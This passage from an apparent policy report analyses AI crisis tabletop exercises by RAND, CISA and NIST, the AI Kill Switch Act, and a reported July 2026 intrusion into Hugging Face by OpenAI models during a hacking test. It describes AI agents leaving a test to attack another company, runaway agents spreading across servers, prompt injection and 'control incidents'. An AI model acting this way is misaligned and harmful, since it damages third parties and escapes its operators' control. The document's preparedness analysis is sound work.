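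RAND plans to test how much attribution would help. In future runs, players may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. If those players still could not agree on a response, the missing information would have mattered less than the first four groups believed.

### A real attack by an unknown agent

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a smaller version of turn 1. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that an autonomous agent system carried out the entire intrusion. The company did not know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one.

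Hugging Face responded before it knew who was behind the attack. It closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. These steps would have been right whether the attacker was a foreign state, a criminal gang or a teenager. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the company had contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it.

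On 21 July, OpenAI announced that two of its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face had described the attack publicly five days earlier. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face learned who was responsible only in the week of the announcement. A hostile government would not have come forward as OpenAI did, so the case provides little evidence of how quickly investigators could identify an attacker that wanted to stay hidden.

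The source, an American company's own test, would also have been awkward for the players because it doesn't fit any of the three causes in the table very well. It resembles the runaway agent, but the government would first have had to call a firm in San Francisco, and Beijing could have contributed little.

People disagreed about how to describe the attack even after they knew where it came from. In the Korea Times, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the description of an AI going rogue because people at OpenAI had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. Both can be right, because OpenAI's staff instructed the models to try complex attacks and the models apparently chose the target themselves.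 A committee would therefore have had trouble classifying the incident as simply an accident or an attack.

The comparison has limits. Nobody died, and the agents were looking for the answers to a test. A company that has repaired its systems can also wait for the investigation to finish, whereas a president would face demands to name a culprit and retaliate after 26 citizens had died.

### What the players could not do

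Every group wanted to shut down the most dangerous or most exposed machines and leave the rest running. To do this, they needed to know which vehicles, drones and robots were in use in the United States and which of them the attackers could reach, but they didn't have that information. For infrastructure, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. The list might show that water supply matters, but it doesn't identify which pumping stations to disconnect immediately.

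Players also lacked the technical means to stop the machines. A manufacturer might normally stop its delivery robots by sending them a command over the internet, but this could fail if the attackers had taken over the robots' software. Some players therefore suggested building physical switches into the machines, and the discussions also implied a need for manual backups. Nobody could fit switches to machines across the country within a week, so they would have to be installed before a crisis. In two runs, groups raised concerns about security and civil rights when they considered what could have been done earlier. An official who can use a switch to stop a dangerous car can also stop a protester's car, and hackers would try to gain control of the switch.

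Even with good information about the machines, the committee would have needed help from the firms that build, sell and operate them. Players were unsure how to coordinate with these companies at short notice. Smith and colleagues do not report that players asked for a list of firms to call, but the players' plan could hardly work without one. The problem was again mostly a lack of knowledge, and preparing the list would take little effort. Manufacturers abroad are harder to deal with, because an American official cannot simply give them orders. If the drones came from China, the committee would need help from a company in a country it suspected of the attack.

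The players also wanted to analyse the AI model behind the attack quickly, to judge the threat and find countermeasures, but they were short of expertise and time. Many pointed out that AI talent is concentrated in private companies, and they were unsure whether the government should build its own team or arrange for AI developers to help in an emergency. A partnership would probably be quicker to set up, but one of those developers might have built the runaway agent. The government would then depend on a suspect for technical advice, much as the FlowGPT cabinets depended on the company they were thinking of restricting.

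Analysts would also need copies of the agent or records of its activity. Players discussed capturing copies, which itself requires hacking skills, and recognised that the government cannot see what happens on private networks unless the owners share it. Hugging Face met another obstacle, which the players do not seem to have foreseen. It wanted to use commercial AI models to examine the records of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. A government team would want to test its tools before an incident.

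Legal power was less of a problem here. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, describes provisions of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, that let the president demand information from companies and let agencies hire experts outside the normal civil service rules. The Act also lets the government keep a reserve of outside executives to call on in an emergency, but no unit of it was active. Congress had last renewed the Act only until September 2025, just before the scenario begins, so players would have needed another renewal to rely on it.

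Secure communication is the most interesting gap because most of the groups apparently overlooked it. In turn 2, all four recommended measures that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Players in only one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks needed for this coordination. The report's opening summary attributes the wish for secure communications to "many participants", which makes the point sound more widespread than the detailed account does.

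The government could not have supplied this missing equipment within the week, and the lack of it was not a matter of power. The exercise shows that three groups of capable people could plan a worldwide response without, as far as the notes record, asking whether the phones worked. A communications engineer reading the scenario might have spotted the problem in a minute, but could not have known that the players could miss it. The players had only two hours, though, and might have reached the question with more time.

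All the groups wanted to attack the agents in turn 2, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a follow-up RAND paper by one of the report's co-authors, examines such weapons along with a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools for fighting the agent. The players also felt they needed to understand the agents' motives. A government can threaten a hostile state because it has some idea of what the state wants to keep, but it has nothing to offer or threaten when it knows neither what the agents want nor how to send them a message.

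The main obstacle to diplomacy was time. Players in every run thought that responding to the agents would require cooperation with China, and that officials would struggle to arrange it within days. They wanted an existing back channel that both sides had already used to discuss runaway AI, and ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. With both in place, Washington could warn Beijing and ask for its help over the same channel while investigators looked for the attacker, which would make the choice between confrontation and cooperation a little less stark.

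Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to help, even by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others feared people would smash equipment the country needed to recover. More information might have narrowed the disagreement, but it was partly about how far a government should encourage citizens to act for themselves.

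### What American law allowed

Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks, none of which is a new legal power. The players were advising a president in an emergency and may have assumed that he could order a shutdown. They also got stuck before the legal question arose, because they could not identify the machine to shut down.

The president has broad emergency powers over communications. Under the Communications Act of 1934, he can close or take over facilities for wire communication if he proclaims a state or threat of war, as Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* explains. For wireless communications, a national emergency is enough. The Institute for Law & AI says the wireless power could arguably cover most of the computers and data centres that run AI systems, because the Act defines the devices so broadly. But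 the institute considers such a use unprecedented and is unsure whether courts would accept it.

These powers are much blunter than the selective shutdown the players wanted, and whether they apply may depend on who is behind the attack. An attack by China would plainly support a proclamation of a threat of war. It is less clear that an attack by software nobody controls would, although JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would constrain a president. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows restrictions on dealings with foreigners, requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, so it would fit an agent from a foreign laboratory much better than one that escaped from an American company's test.

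American developers had no general duty even to keep a way of switching off their own models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to close this gap.

According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the act would require large developers to keep the ability to limit access to a model, disable some of its functions or shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps in proportion to the danger, and the company would carry them out. One trigger is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

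The 26 deaths in Los Angeles would pass that threshold, but only once officials knew that an AI system had caused them without anyone intending it. The committee learns this in turn 2. By then an order to the developer might achieve little, because a company can switch off the model on its own servers but might not be able to stop agents that have spread to other people's servers. The bill deals with AI developers, so it also would not help officials stop a fleet of robots whose manufacturer they could not reach.

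According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents started inside a test and then left it. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but in RAND's scenario the agents are in factories around the world after seven days.

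## When a model gives biological or cyber capability: RAND's later exercises

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, software caused the damage by itself. In two of RAND's later scenarios, Viral Uplift and Cyber Surprise, people gain new abilities with an AI model's help, a gain researchers call *uplift*. Restricting the model is less useful in these cases because a virus or a list of software flaws still exists after a company switches off its servers.

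### A pandemic that starts with an AI-generated virus

In Viral Uplift, an AI-generated virus has escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, and several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. The players had to deal with both the pandemic and the people who might cause another. According to Shenk and colleagues, the ten exercises had 119 players, about twelve in each, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

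Their recommendations depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. A force multiplier mostly helps trained biologists work faster, so intelligence agencies can concentrate on the fairly small number of people with the necessary skills and laboratories. With a game changer, many more people could become dangerous than any agency can watch, so restricting the models looks more attractive. But a model that powerful is also more worth stealing or copying, which would make a restriction harder to maintain.

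Players therefore debated whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on particular threat actors. Restricting a model could also hurt the pandemic response, since scientists might want to use the same model to look for a vaccine. Shenk and colleagues list the tension between security and progress in science and commerce among the issues that shaped the players' advice.

The players also had to consider when to threaten or escalate against a country that was acquiring such weapons. The accident in the scenario makes this decision harder, because fear of retaliation may stop a government from using a virus deliberately but does little to prevent a leak from its laboratory.

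### Why players turned from containment to resilience

A summary of the report by Shenk and colleagues on the website ThinkTankWeekly describes containing advanced AI capabilities as "likely infeasible". According to this summary, players consistently prioritized medical countermeasures (such as vaccines and treatments), partnerships with companies and ways to detect threats. RAND's own summary is more cautious and treats the choice between restricting models and pursuing attackers as a matter of judgment. ThinkTankWeekly also mentions a need for both approaches, so "infeasible" probably means that the government could not rely on containment, not that it should abandon it.

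Players have good reasons to think so in this scenario. An order to an AI company cannot stop a virus that is already infecting people. It also applies only to the models that the company controls, while the states in the race may have their own. Attackers can switch to an equally capable open-weight model if one is available, as the criminals could in the second turn of the FlowGPT exercises.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five groups are trying to produce such a virus, and each has a 10% chance of releasing one within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. A restriction that stops three of the groups cuts this to 19%. Early warning and vaccines that halve the deaths in any pandemic would reduce the expected deaths by about as much, and doing both would reduce them by more than three-quarters. But if the three groups can switch to another model, the restriction achieves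 nothing, while early warning and vaccines still halve the deaths. So a player who doubted that containment would work could still favour trying it, provided the government also prepared for failure.

Players named better biological surveillance and early warning as their highest-priority need. A surveillance system might alert officials when hospitals in several cities report the same unusual illness. Officials could then respond without knowing which model the attackers used, or even whether there was an attack. The system would also help against natural outbreaks, so it would be worth the money even if no AI-generated virus ever appeared. But it detects a disease only after people are ill. The players also wanted the government to monitor who was acquiring the capability and to strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence, which could allow it to act earlier.

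Two exercises by other hosts also dealt with AI and biology. FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, reports on a simulation in which an AI-engineered pathogen spreads around the world. It calls for regulation, for investment and cooperation to improve pandemic preparedness, and for more use of AI's life-saving applications. FP Analytics worked with CEPI, an organisation that funds vaccine development, and combined the players' ideas with its own research, so it is hard to tell how much of the advice came from the players.

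The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, held an exercise at the 2025 Munich Security Conference with leaders from government, industry, universities and think tanks. NTI (2025) expects AI tools for biological design to become easier to misuse and the possible harm to grow. But it concludes that pragmatic solutions exist, and it rejects a simple choice between optimism and alarm. Both exercises suggest that RAND is not alone in its interest in preparedness, though, like RAND's, they started from a biological disaster.

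### Cyber Surprise and the decision to disclose

In Cyber Surprise, American intelligence discovers that China has developed LING MAO, a fictional AI system that can analyse software, write it and repair its flaws. American agencies have long used such flaws to enter Chinese networks, but they are losing access because LING MAO is repairing the flaws at unprecedented speed. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, describes the six sessions RAND held in 2025. The players again acted as the Principals Committee, and in some sessions they included former senior national security officials.

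Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to China but doesn't prove that its government is responsible. LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". Their fear of a lasting shift in the balance of power made them more willing to risk retaliation.

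Players had reason to hurry. If LING MAO repaired a fifth of the remaining flaws every day, the United States would have only about a fifth of its original access after a week. Players who waited for reliable attribution might no longer be able to act once they had it. But attacking early could start a conflict with a government that had only repaired its own computers.

Each of these plans depends on secrecy. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) explain that cyber capabilities often lose value once a government discloses them. A missile test can make a threat more believable without making the missile useless, but a public demonstration of a cyber weapon may prompt the other side to fix the flaw it exploits. The players therefore had reasons to keep quiet, but the United States could also have gained from telling some people what it knew. The table lists the main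 choices that follow from the scenario, though the article doesn't report that players debated them in this form.

| What the United States could disclose | To whom | Possible gain | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What LING MAO can do | Taiwan and other allies | They can strengthen their defences | A leak would show Beijing how much American intelligence knows |
| The flaws that American agencies exploit | Companies that make the software | They can repair the flaws for American users too | The agencies lose their access |
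| Its remaining access to Chinese networks | Beijing | The implied threat may deter an attack | China looks for the access and closes it |
| Its suspicion that LING MAO is out of control | Beijing | The two governments can work together to stop it | China learns what the United States suspects and may use the theory as an excuse |

The fear of losing access is also an argument for telling software companies about the flaws. Suppose an American bank uses the same software as a Chinese ministry. If LING MAO is about to repair the ministry's copy, American agencies lose only a few days of access by telling the company now, and the bank gets a repair before an attacker can use the flaw against it. The argument is weaker for flaws that LING MAO might never find, or for software that nobody outside China uses.

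Telling Taiwan is harder. A warning in the first turn could give its telephone companies several days to prepare, but a warning after the attacks would mostly confirm what they already knew. A leak could damage American intelligence for years. Disclosing LING MAO's abilities without revealing how American agencies learned of them might reduce the danger, though China could probably guess some of the agencies' methods.

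The players were also unsure how far comparable American models had progressed. If an American company had a similar model, officials would have to decide who should get it. Giving it to banks and telephone companies would help them repair their systems, while releasing it to everyone would also help attackers. Officials might prefer to limit it to a few defenders, but they couldn't arrange that quickly if they didn't know the model existed.

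### When players could still have blocked a model

Players in Viral Uplift considered restricting models, but by then it was too late to prevent the first virus. A restriction could at most slow groups that did not yet have the capability, and only if they used a model that somebody could still withdraw.

In Cyber Surprise, no American authority could approve or block LING MAO because it belonged to China. The closest thing to withdrawing it was sabotage, a covert action very different from a regulator's order to a company. The opportunity for sabotage was greatest at the beginning, when the United States still had some access to Chinese networks, and it shrank as LING MAO repaired them.

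In Two Moonshots, the government had a better opportunity to demand independent tests or a say over deployment. An American company told it that a model had crossed a threshold for artificial general intelligence and asked for direct support, which officials could have made conditional on those demands. Predd and colleagues report that players often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried more about safety were inclined towards an understanding with China, even if it reduced America's lead. Most of this advice is about how fast the two countries should develop AI rather than whether the company should release the model.

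RAND's key takeaways for Viral Uplift and Two Moonshots do not identify a law that officials could use to stop a release. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* comes closer by recommending playbooks for dealing with powerful AI companies, covering measures from information-sharing to emergency intervention. Officials would be no better prepared than the players unless such a playbook identified who can order an intervention.

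### What recurred across the games

Girven announced in 2025 that RAND would eventually combine its lessons from different scenarios into practical recommendations. RAND has since published a synthesis of 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, and Remote Control. The synthesis covers the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players thought necessary when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse".

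The report on economic and societal impacts also covers 26 games, but these ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". A third RAND synthesis covers 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. Adding the three totals would probably count some games more than once, because the periods overlap, "Business and Civil Society" appears in both sets of 26, and the European Energy games may appear in two of the reports.

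The table compares the scenarios for which RAND or *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* gives specific findings. It includes Societal Warfare, in which China exploits American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven games that used this scenario.

| Scenario | Games | What the government needed to know about AI | More particular to the scenario |
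|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Whether reaching artificial general intelligence first gives a lasting advantage | Capital, energy and data for American AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | How the model behind the attack works | Ways to stop robots and vehicles |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | How capable Chinese and American models are | Use of disappearing access to Chinese networks |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Who is acquiring the biological capability | Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
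| Societal Warfare | 7 | What frontier AI developers are doing | Public trust and cooperation between federal and state officials |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | What frontier models can do, from the government's own tests | Taxes, retraining and income support |

Better knowledge of AI appears in every row, but the kind of knowledge differs. A laboratory that tests American models would help with the last row but would not tell officials what a Chinese system can do. In Societal Warfare and the economic games, the entries come from RAND's recommendations to policymakers, so they may partly reflect the researchers' own judgment. Attribution was a problem in Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare, but it matters much less when AI is putting people out of work. Players in nearly every economic game warned that AI could displace workers faster than existing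 programmes could help them.

### Whether agreement is a reason to invest

RAND looks for themes that recur across games and turns them into recommendations. A sensible argument for this is that nobody knows which crisis will happen, so a government should prefer measures that would help in many crises over those that would help in only one.

But the number of scenarios in which players want a measure depends on which scenarios RAND chose. Two of the five in the 26-game synthesis are about energy, which favors measures that protect energy supplies. Viral Uplift is not among the five, so a count across them could easily miss early warning of disease, the top priority in Viral Uplift's ten games. A measure that would prevent one catastrophic pandemic may be worth more than one that helps slightly in five smaller crises.

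The format could also produce some of the agreement. Players have only two hours, and in Two Moonshots they discussed courses of action that their staffs presented. If the staff's list doesn't include blocking a release, players may not think of it, or may assume that the president can't do it. In the Societal Warfare games, notetakers filled in a standard template, and RAND's analysts then searched the completed templates for playbooks. These methods may help explain why every series ends with a request for playbooks.

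RAND researchers took part as players in Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare, and some of them may have brought in ideas that RAND was already discussing. Three weeks after the Viral Uplift report appeared, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry more resilient without restricting the pace of progress. Mueller also co-wrote the Societal Warfare report.

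Another part of RAND held a workshop on AI and biology in January 2026 with Helena, a partner organisation. The workshop was titled "From Risk to Resilience" (RAND, *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, 2026), so the 22 participants knew the preferred direction before they started. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) advises governments to set up a decision-making framework before they know exactly what AI-enabled cyberattacks can do. This advice resembles the players' request for playbooks, but it also comes from RAND, so it is weak evidence that outsiders would agree.

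Funding is a less convincing explanation. Donors to the 26-game synthesis include Good Ventures, Longview and Coefficient Giving, which also support work on the risks of advanced AI, but RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. RAND paid for the economic and Societal Warfare reports with its own money, and those reports also recommend that the government learn more about frontier AI.

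The request for independent evaluation of models has better support than most of the recurring requests because players faced specific decisions that depended on it. In Two Moonshots, players had to judge whether a company had really reached artificial general intelligence before they could sensibly decide whether to support the company. The officials in the FlowGPT exercises, most of whom had no connection with RAND's American games, also could not check a developer's claims.

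The players' preference for resilience over containment is harder to assess because Viral Uplift begins after containment has failed. In the illustrative ratings by Mengesha and colleagues, containing a model's deployment stopped a crisis outright far more often than mobilising institutions did, which favours containment. RAND could test the preference by starting Viral Uplift six months earlier, when a developer wants to release the model and government testers have doubts. Staff would offer players a delay, a restricted release and more money for early warning. If most groups still chose early warning alone, the pandemic in the current scenario could no longer explain their choice.

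## Passing an incident report between companies and agencies: the CISA exercise of 2024

On 13 June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The exercise dealt with an earlier stage of an incident than RAND's, whose players always began with a prepared briefing. In a real incident, the first evidence may be an odd entry in a company's records, and an employee has to notice it and work out whom to tell.

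### Who took part

More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the branch of CISA that plans and works with companies, led the session. The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Departments of Defense and Justice, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence took part. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 15 companies participated and that the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

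CISA named 13 of the companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller firms that sell protection for AI systems, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. Anthropic and Google are not on the list, though CISA mentioned other firms without naming them. OpenAI's head of security and Microsoft's chief cybersecurity adviser commented publicly on the exercise for their companies. People in these jobs can have a server isolated within minutes, but they would probably have to ask someone more senior before withdrawing their company's main product.

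CISA did not at first disclose the exercise's fictional incident. Withholding such details is standard practice, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Within days, CISA published the scenario document, according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience* from WaterISAC, which provides security news to water companies. The document divides the exercise into three modules, much as RAND divides its games into turns.

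The organisers also had to settle what an AI incident was. Clayton Romans, the collaborative's associate director, told CyberScoop that an attack might endanger an AI system or another system that an AI had created. He wanted companies new to this work to share a vocabulary with those that had worked with CISA for years. A shared vocabulary matters because employees usually check whether an event counts as an incident before they report it. If a developer's staff use the word only for stolen data, they may not report a model that an attacker has secretly altered.

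### The path of a report

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives: to explore what companies and agencies could tell each other, examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, find weaknesses in both sides' plans, and assess what each side needs from the other.

In an invented example, a water company uses an AI assistant to plan maintenance, and one morning the assistant sends repair crews to the wrong pumping stations. The table restates CISA's objectives as questions about this case.

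| Stage | Questions for the companies | Questions for the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Is this a fault or an attack, and who can tell? | Has anyone else reported something similar? |
| Telling | Who calls the model's developer, and who calls the government? | Which agency takes the call, and which others does it inform? |
| Sharing | What can we hand over without exposing customers or trade secrets? | What do we need, and may we pass it to other companies or allied governments? |
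| Recovering | When is it safe to switch the assistant on again? | How do we warn other users of the same model? |

The water company may have trouble with the first question because it may not know whether the assistant made an ordinary mistake or followed instructions that somebody hid in a document, an attack known as *prompt injection*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that experts at a government workshop in May 2026 warned that ordinary network monitoring may miss such an attack. They added that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so engineers may be unable to reproduce the fault.

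The company would then probably call the firm that sold it the assistant. That firm may have built the assistant on a developer's model and run it on a third company's computers, so the evidence could be spread among several businesses. The workshop's participants wanted contracts to state more clearly who must notify whom. Without clear terms, the seller might spend a day deciding whether the problem is its responsibility.

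Romans told Axios that the exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact at each company in an AI incident, and helped the companies find their contacts in government. Having the right contacts can decide whether a report arrives at all. Suppose the water company, the seller and the developer each have a 70% chance of passing on a report. If each knows only the next one in the chain, the report reaches CISA 34% of the time. If all three know about the attack and can call CISA directly, at least one of them does so 97% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller, because the same legal worries could stop all three from reporting.

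CISA could have collected the names and telephone numbers by email, but a meeting may help because people with only a half-formed suspicion are more willing to call someone they have met. Staff change jobs, so a contact list from June 2024 would need regular updating.

It is hard to say what else the participants learned. The companies' statements in CISA's press release are all favourable, as one would expect. CISA's page on the exercises includes the first scenario but no after-action report, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies gave good answers or where they had difficulty.

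### The second exercise and the playbook

CISA held another exercise later in 2024, this time with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their work. The participants tested a draft playbook for responding to AI security incidents. This was a more demanding use of a tabletop, because people who try to follow a written plan soon find steps they don't understand.

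CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. All sharing under it is voluntary. The playbook contains a checklist for companies that want to report an incident or a weakness, covering what happened, how they detected it, which AI systems it affects and what technical traces the attacker left. It also explains what CISA may do with the information.

A company under attack has good reasons to share information, because it may get help and may learn that the same attacker has hit its competitors. Its reasons are much weaker when its own model has caused the harm, because a report could lead to lawsuits, bad publicity or an order to stop. FlowGPT's developer was in this position in the European exercises, and officials knew only what it chose to tell them.

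NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May 2026 workshop, distinguishes *information sharing*, a continuous exchange in several directions from which everyone learns, from *incident reporting*, a formal notification to a designated authority. CISA's exercises rehearsed information sharing. A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to stay on the market also needs incident reports, especially from companies reluctant to send them.

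Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a developer's security staff might hesitate to tell CISA about a suspicious event because CISA's parent department could use the report as evidence for a shutdown order. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring some reports or protecting companies that report early.

### From CISA to NIST

Since 2025, much of the work on AI incidents has moved to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for building AI into existing incident response, and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the passage that puts NIST in the lead. On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on the subject.

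On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they include shutting down undesired behaviour, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. The article names several NIST publications as the basis for the practices but does not mention CISA's playbook. The playbook no longer seems central to the government's effort, though it may still be in use. In September 2025, eight months after the playbook appeared, CISA's own page on the exercises still described it as a future publication.

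CISA's next tabletop programme has a different subject, recovery from cyberattacks and natural disasters. MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, announced the exercises in October 2026. Operators of critical infrastructure will practise isolating damaged systems and restoring essential services. This focus fits the preference for resilience among RAND's Viral Uplift players.

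The US Army has also included AI companies in a tabletop exercise, but as suppliers. On 27 April 2026 it invited 14 executives from firms including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to the Pentagon, where they considered a scenario in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. According to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, which carries the Army's own account, the executives had to identify existing AI products that would help the defenders. The Army did not ask them what they would do if one of those products were the problem.

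### When the AI system is the source

The October 2026 practices deal with a kind of event that the 2024 exercise hardly covered. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. The three agencies define a *control incident* as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits set by their operator. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the agencies' examples, including unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery. The agencies separately define a near-miss as a case in which such an event was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. Both terms officially begin with "SI", for "super intelligence", because the Trump administration has told agencies to use that phrase for AI.

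The word "uninstructed" matters a great deal, because the agencies treat an agent that misbehaves through prompt injection as having followed instructions, even though an attacker gave them. The table applies this definition, and the description Romans gave in 2024, to four events.

| Event | AI incident as Romans described it in 2024 | Control incident under the 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|
| A thief breaks in and alters a company's model | Yes | No, the model is the target |
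| Hidden instructions make an agent leak customers' files | Yes | No, an attacker instructed it |
| An agent leaves its test and breaks into another company | Not for the agent's developer, whose own system is unharmed | Yes |
| Criminals use a working model to attack hospitals | Doubtful, because the model itself may be unharmed | No, the criminals instructed it |

The third event resembles the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face could have reported a break-in under the older description, but OpenAI could have argued that nothing had happened to its own models. Under the new definition, OpenAI would have something to report, though it could still dispute how far its instructions had led the agents to attack.

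The last event, the FlowGPT case, fits neither description well. A hospital would report an ordinary cyberattack and might not know that the attackers had used a model. The developer might see the misuse but have no incident of its own to report. Yet a government might well consider restricting a model in this situation, as the June 2026 jailbreak report about Claude Fable 5 illustrates.

NIST seems to be aware of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, from November 2026, reports that the institute plans to revise its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also wants to form a group of interested organisations, which may hold tabletop exercises. Criminal misuse would be a good subject for one, because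 participants would quickly have to decide who reports it.

### Nobody had to decide about a model

None of CISA's four objectives required participants to decide whether a model should stay available. A company might have said during play that it would take a damaged system offline as a normal part of responding to an attack. But the exercise did not require officials to order an unwilling company to do so, or companies to choose between their customers and a government's request.

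This probably made the exercise easier to hold. Companies are more willing to send their security staff to a meeting about shared threats than to one about whether the state should shut them down. CISA needed the companies' cooperation to write a playbook, and could have lost that cooperation in an argument about its powers.

It also means that success in Reston is weak evidence of how the government would handle a release decision. CISA might receive a developer's report within an hour, with the model version and technical traces, and the government could still spend a week arguing about who should act on it. The RAND exercises start roughly where CISA's stop. A combined exercise would have the security staff write the report in the morning and give it to the officials in the afternoon, with any mistakes and omissions left in. The officials would then have to decide using the kind of evidence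 they would get in a real incident.

### The exercises companies run for themselves

Companies could rehearse such decisions on their own. On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. According to the version Ya Libnan republished as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The cause could be agents escaping from an internal test or a criminal using a model already on sale. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

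An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The existence of these exercises is unremarkable because large companies often rehearse emergencies, as Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* points out.

According to Axios, the companies' planning concentrates on educating members of Congress quickly, because executives expect a public revolt and want to influence the laws that follow. CISA's participants, by contrast, had worked on getting technical facts to the people who could repair the damage. Axios relied largely on unnamed insiders, though, and people who talk to political reporters may know more about a company's lobbying plans than about its engineers' drills. The companies may also rehearse switching off a model, without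 anyone outside knowing.

If government officials do not attend an exercise, they cannot learn how long a company's executives argue before telling anyone about an incident, or which executives can withdraw a model at night. They also cannot correct the executives' mistakes about the government. For example, if the players assume that CISA will warn every hospital within an hour, nobody in the room can tell them that CISA has no list of the hospitals that use the model.

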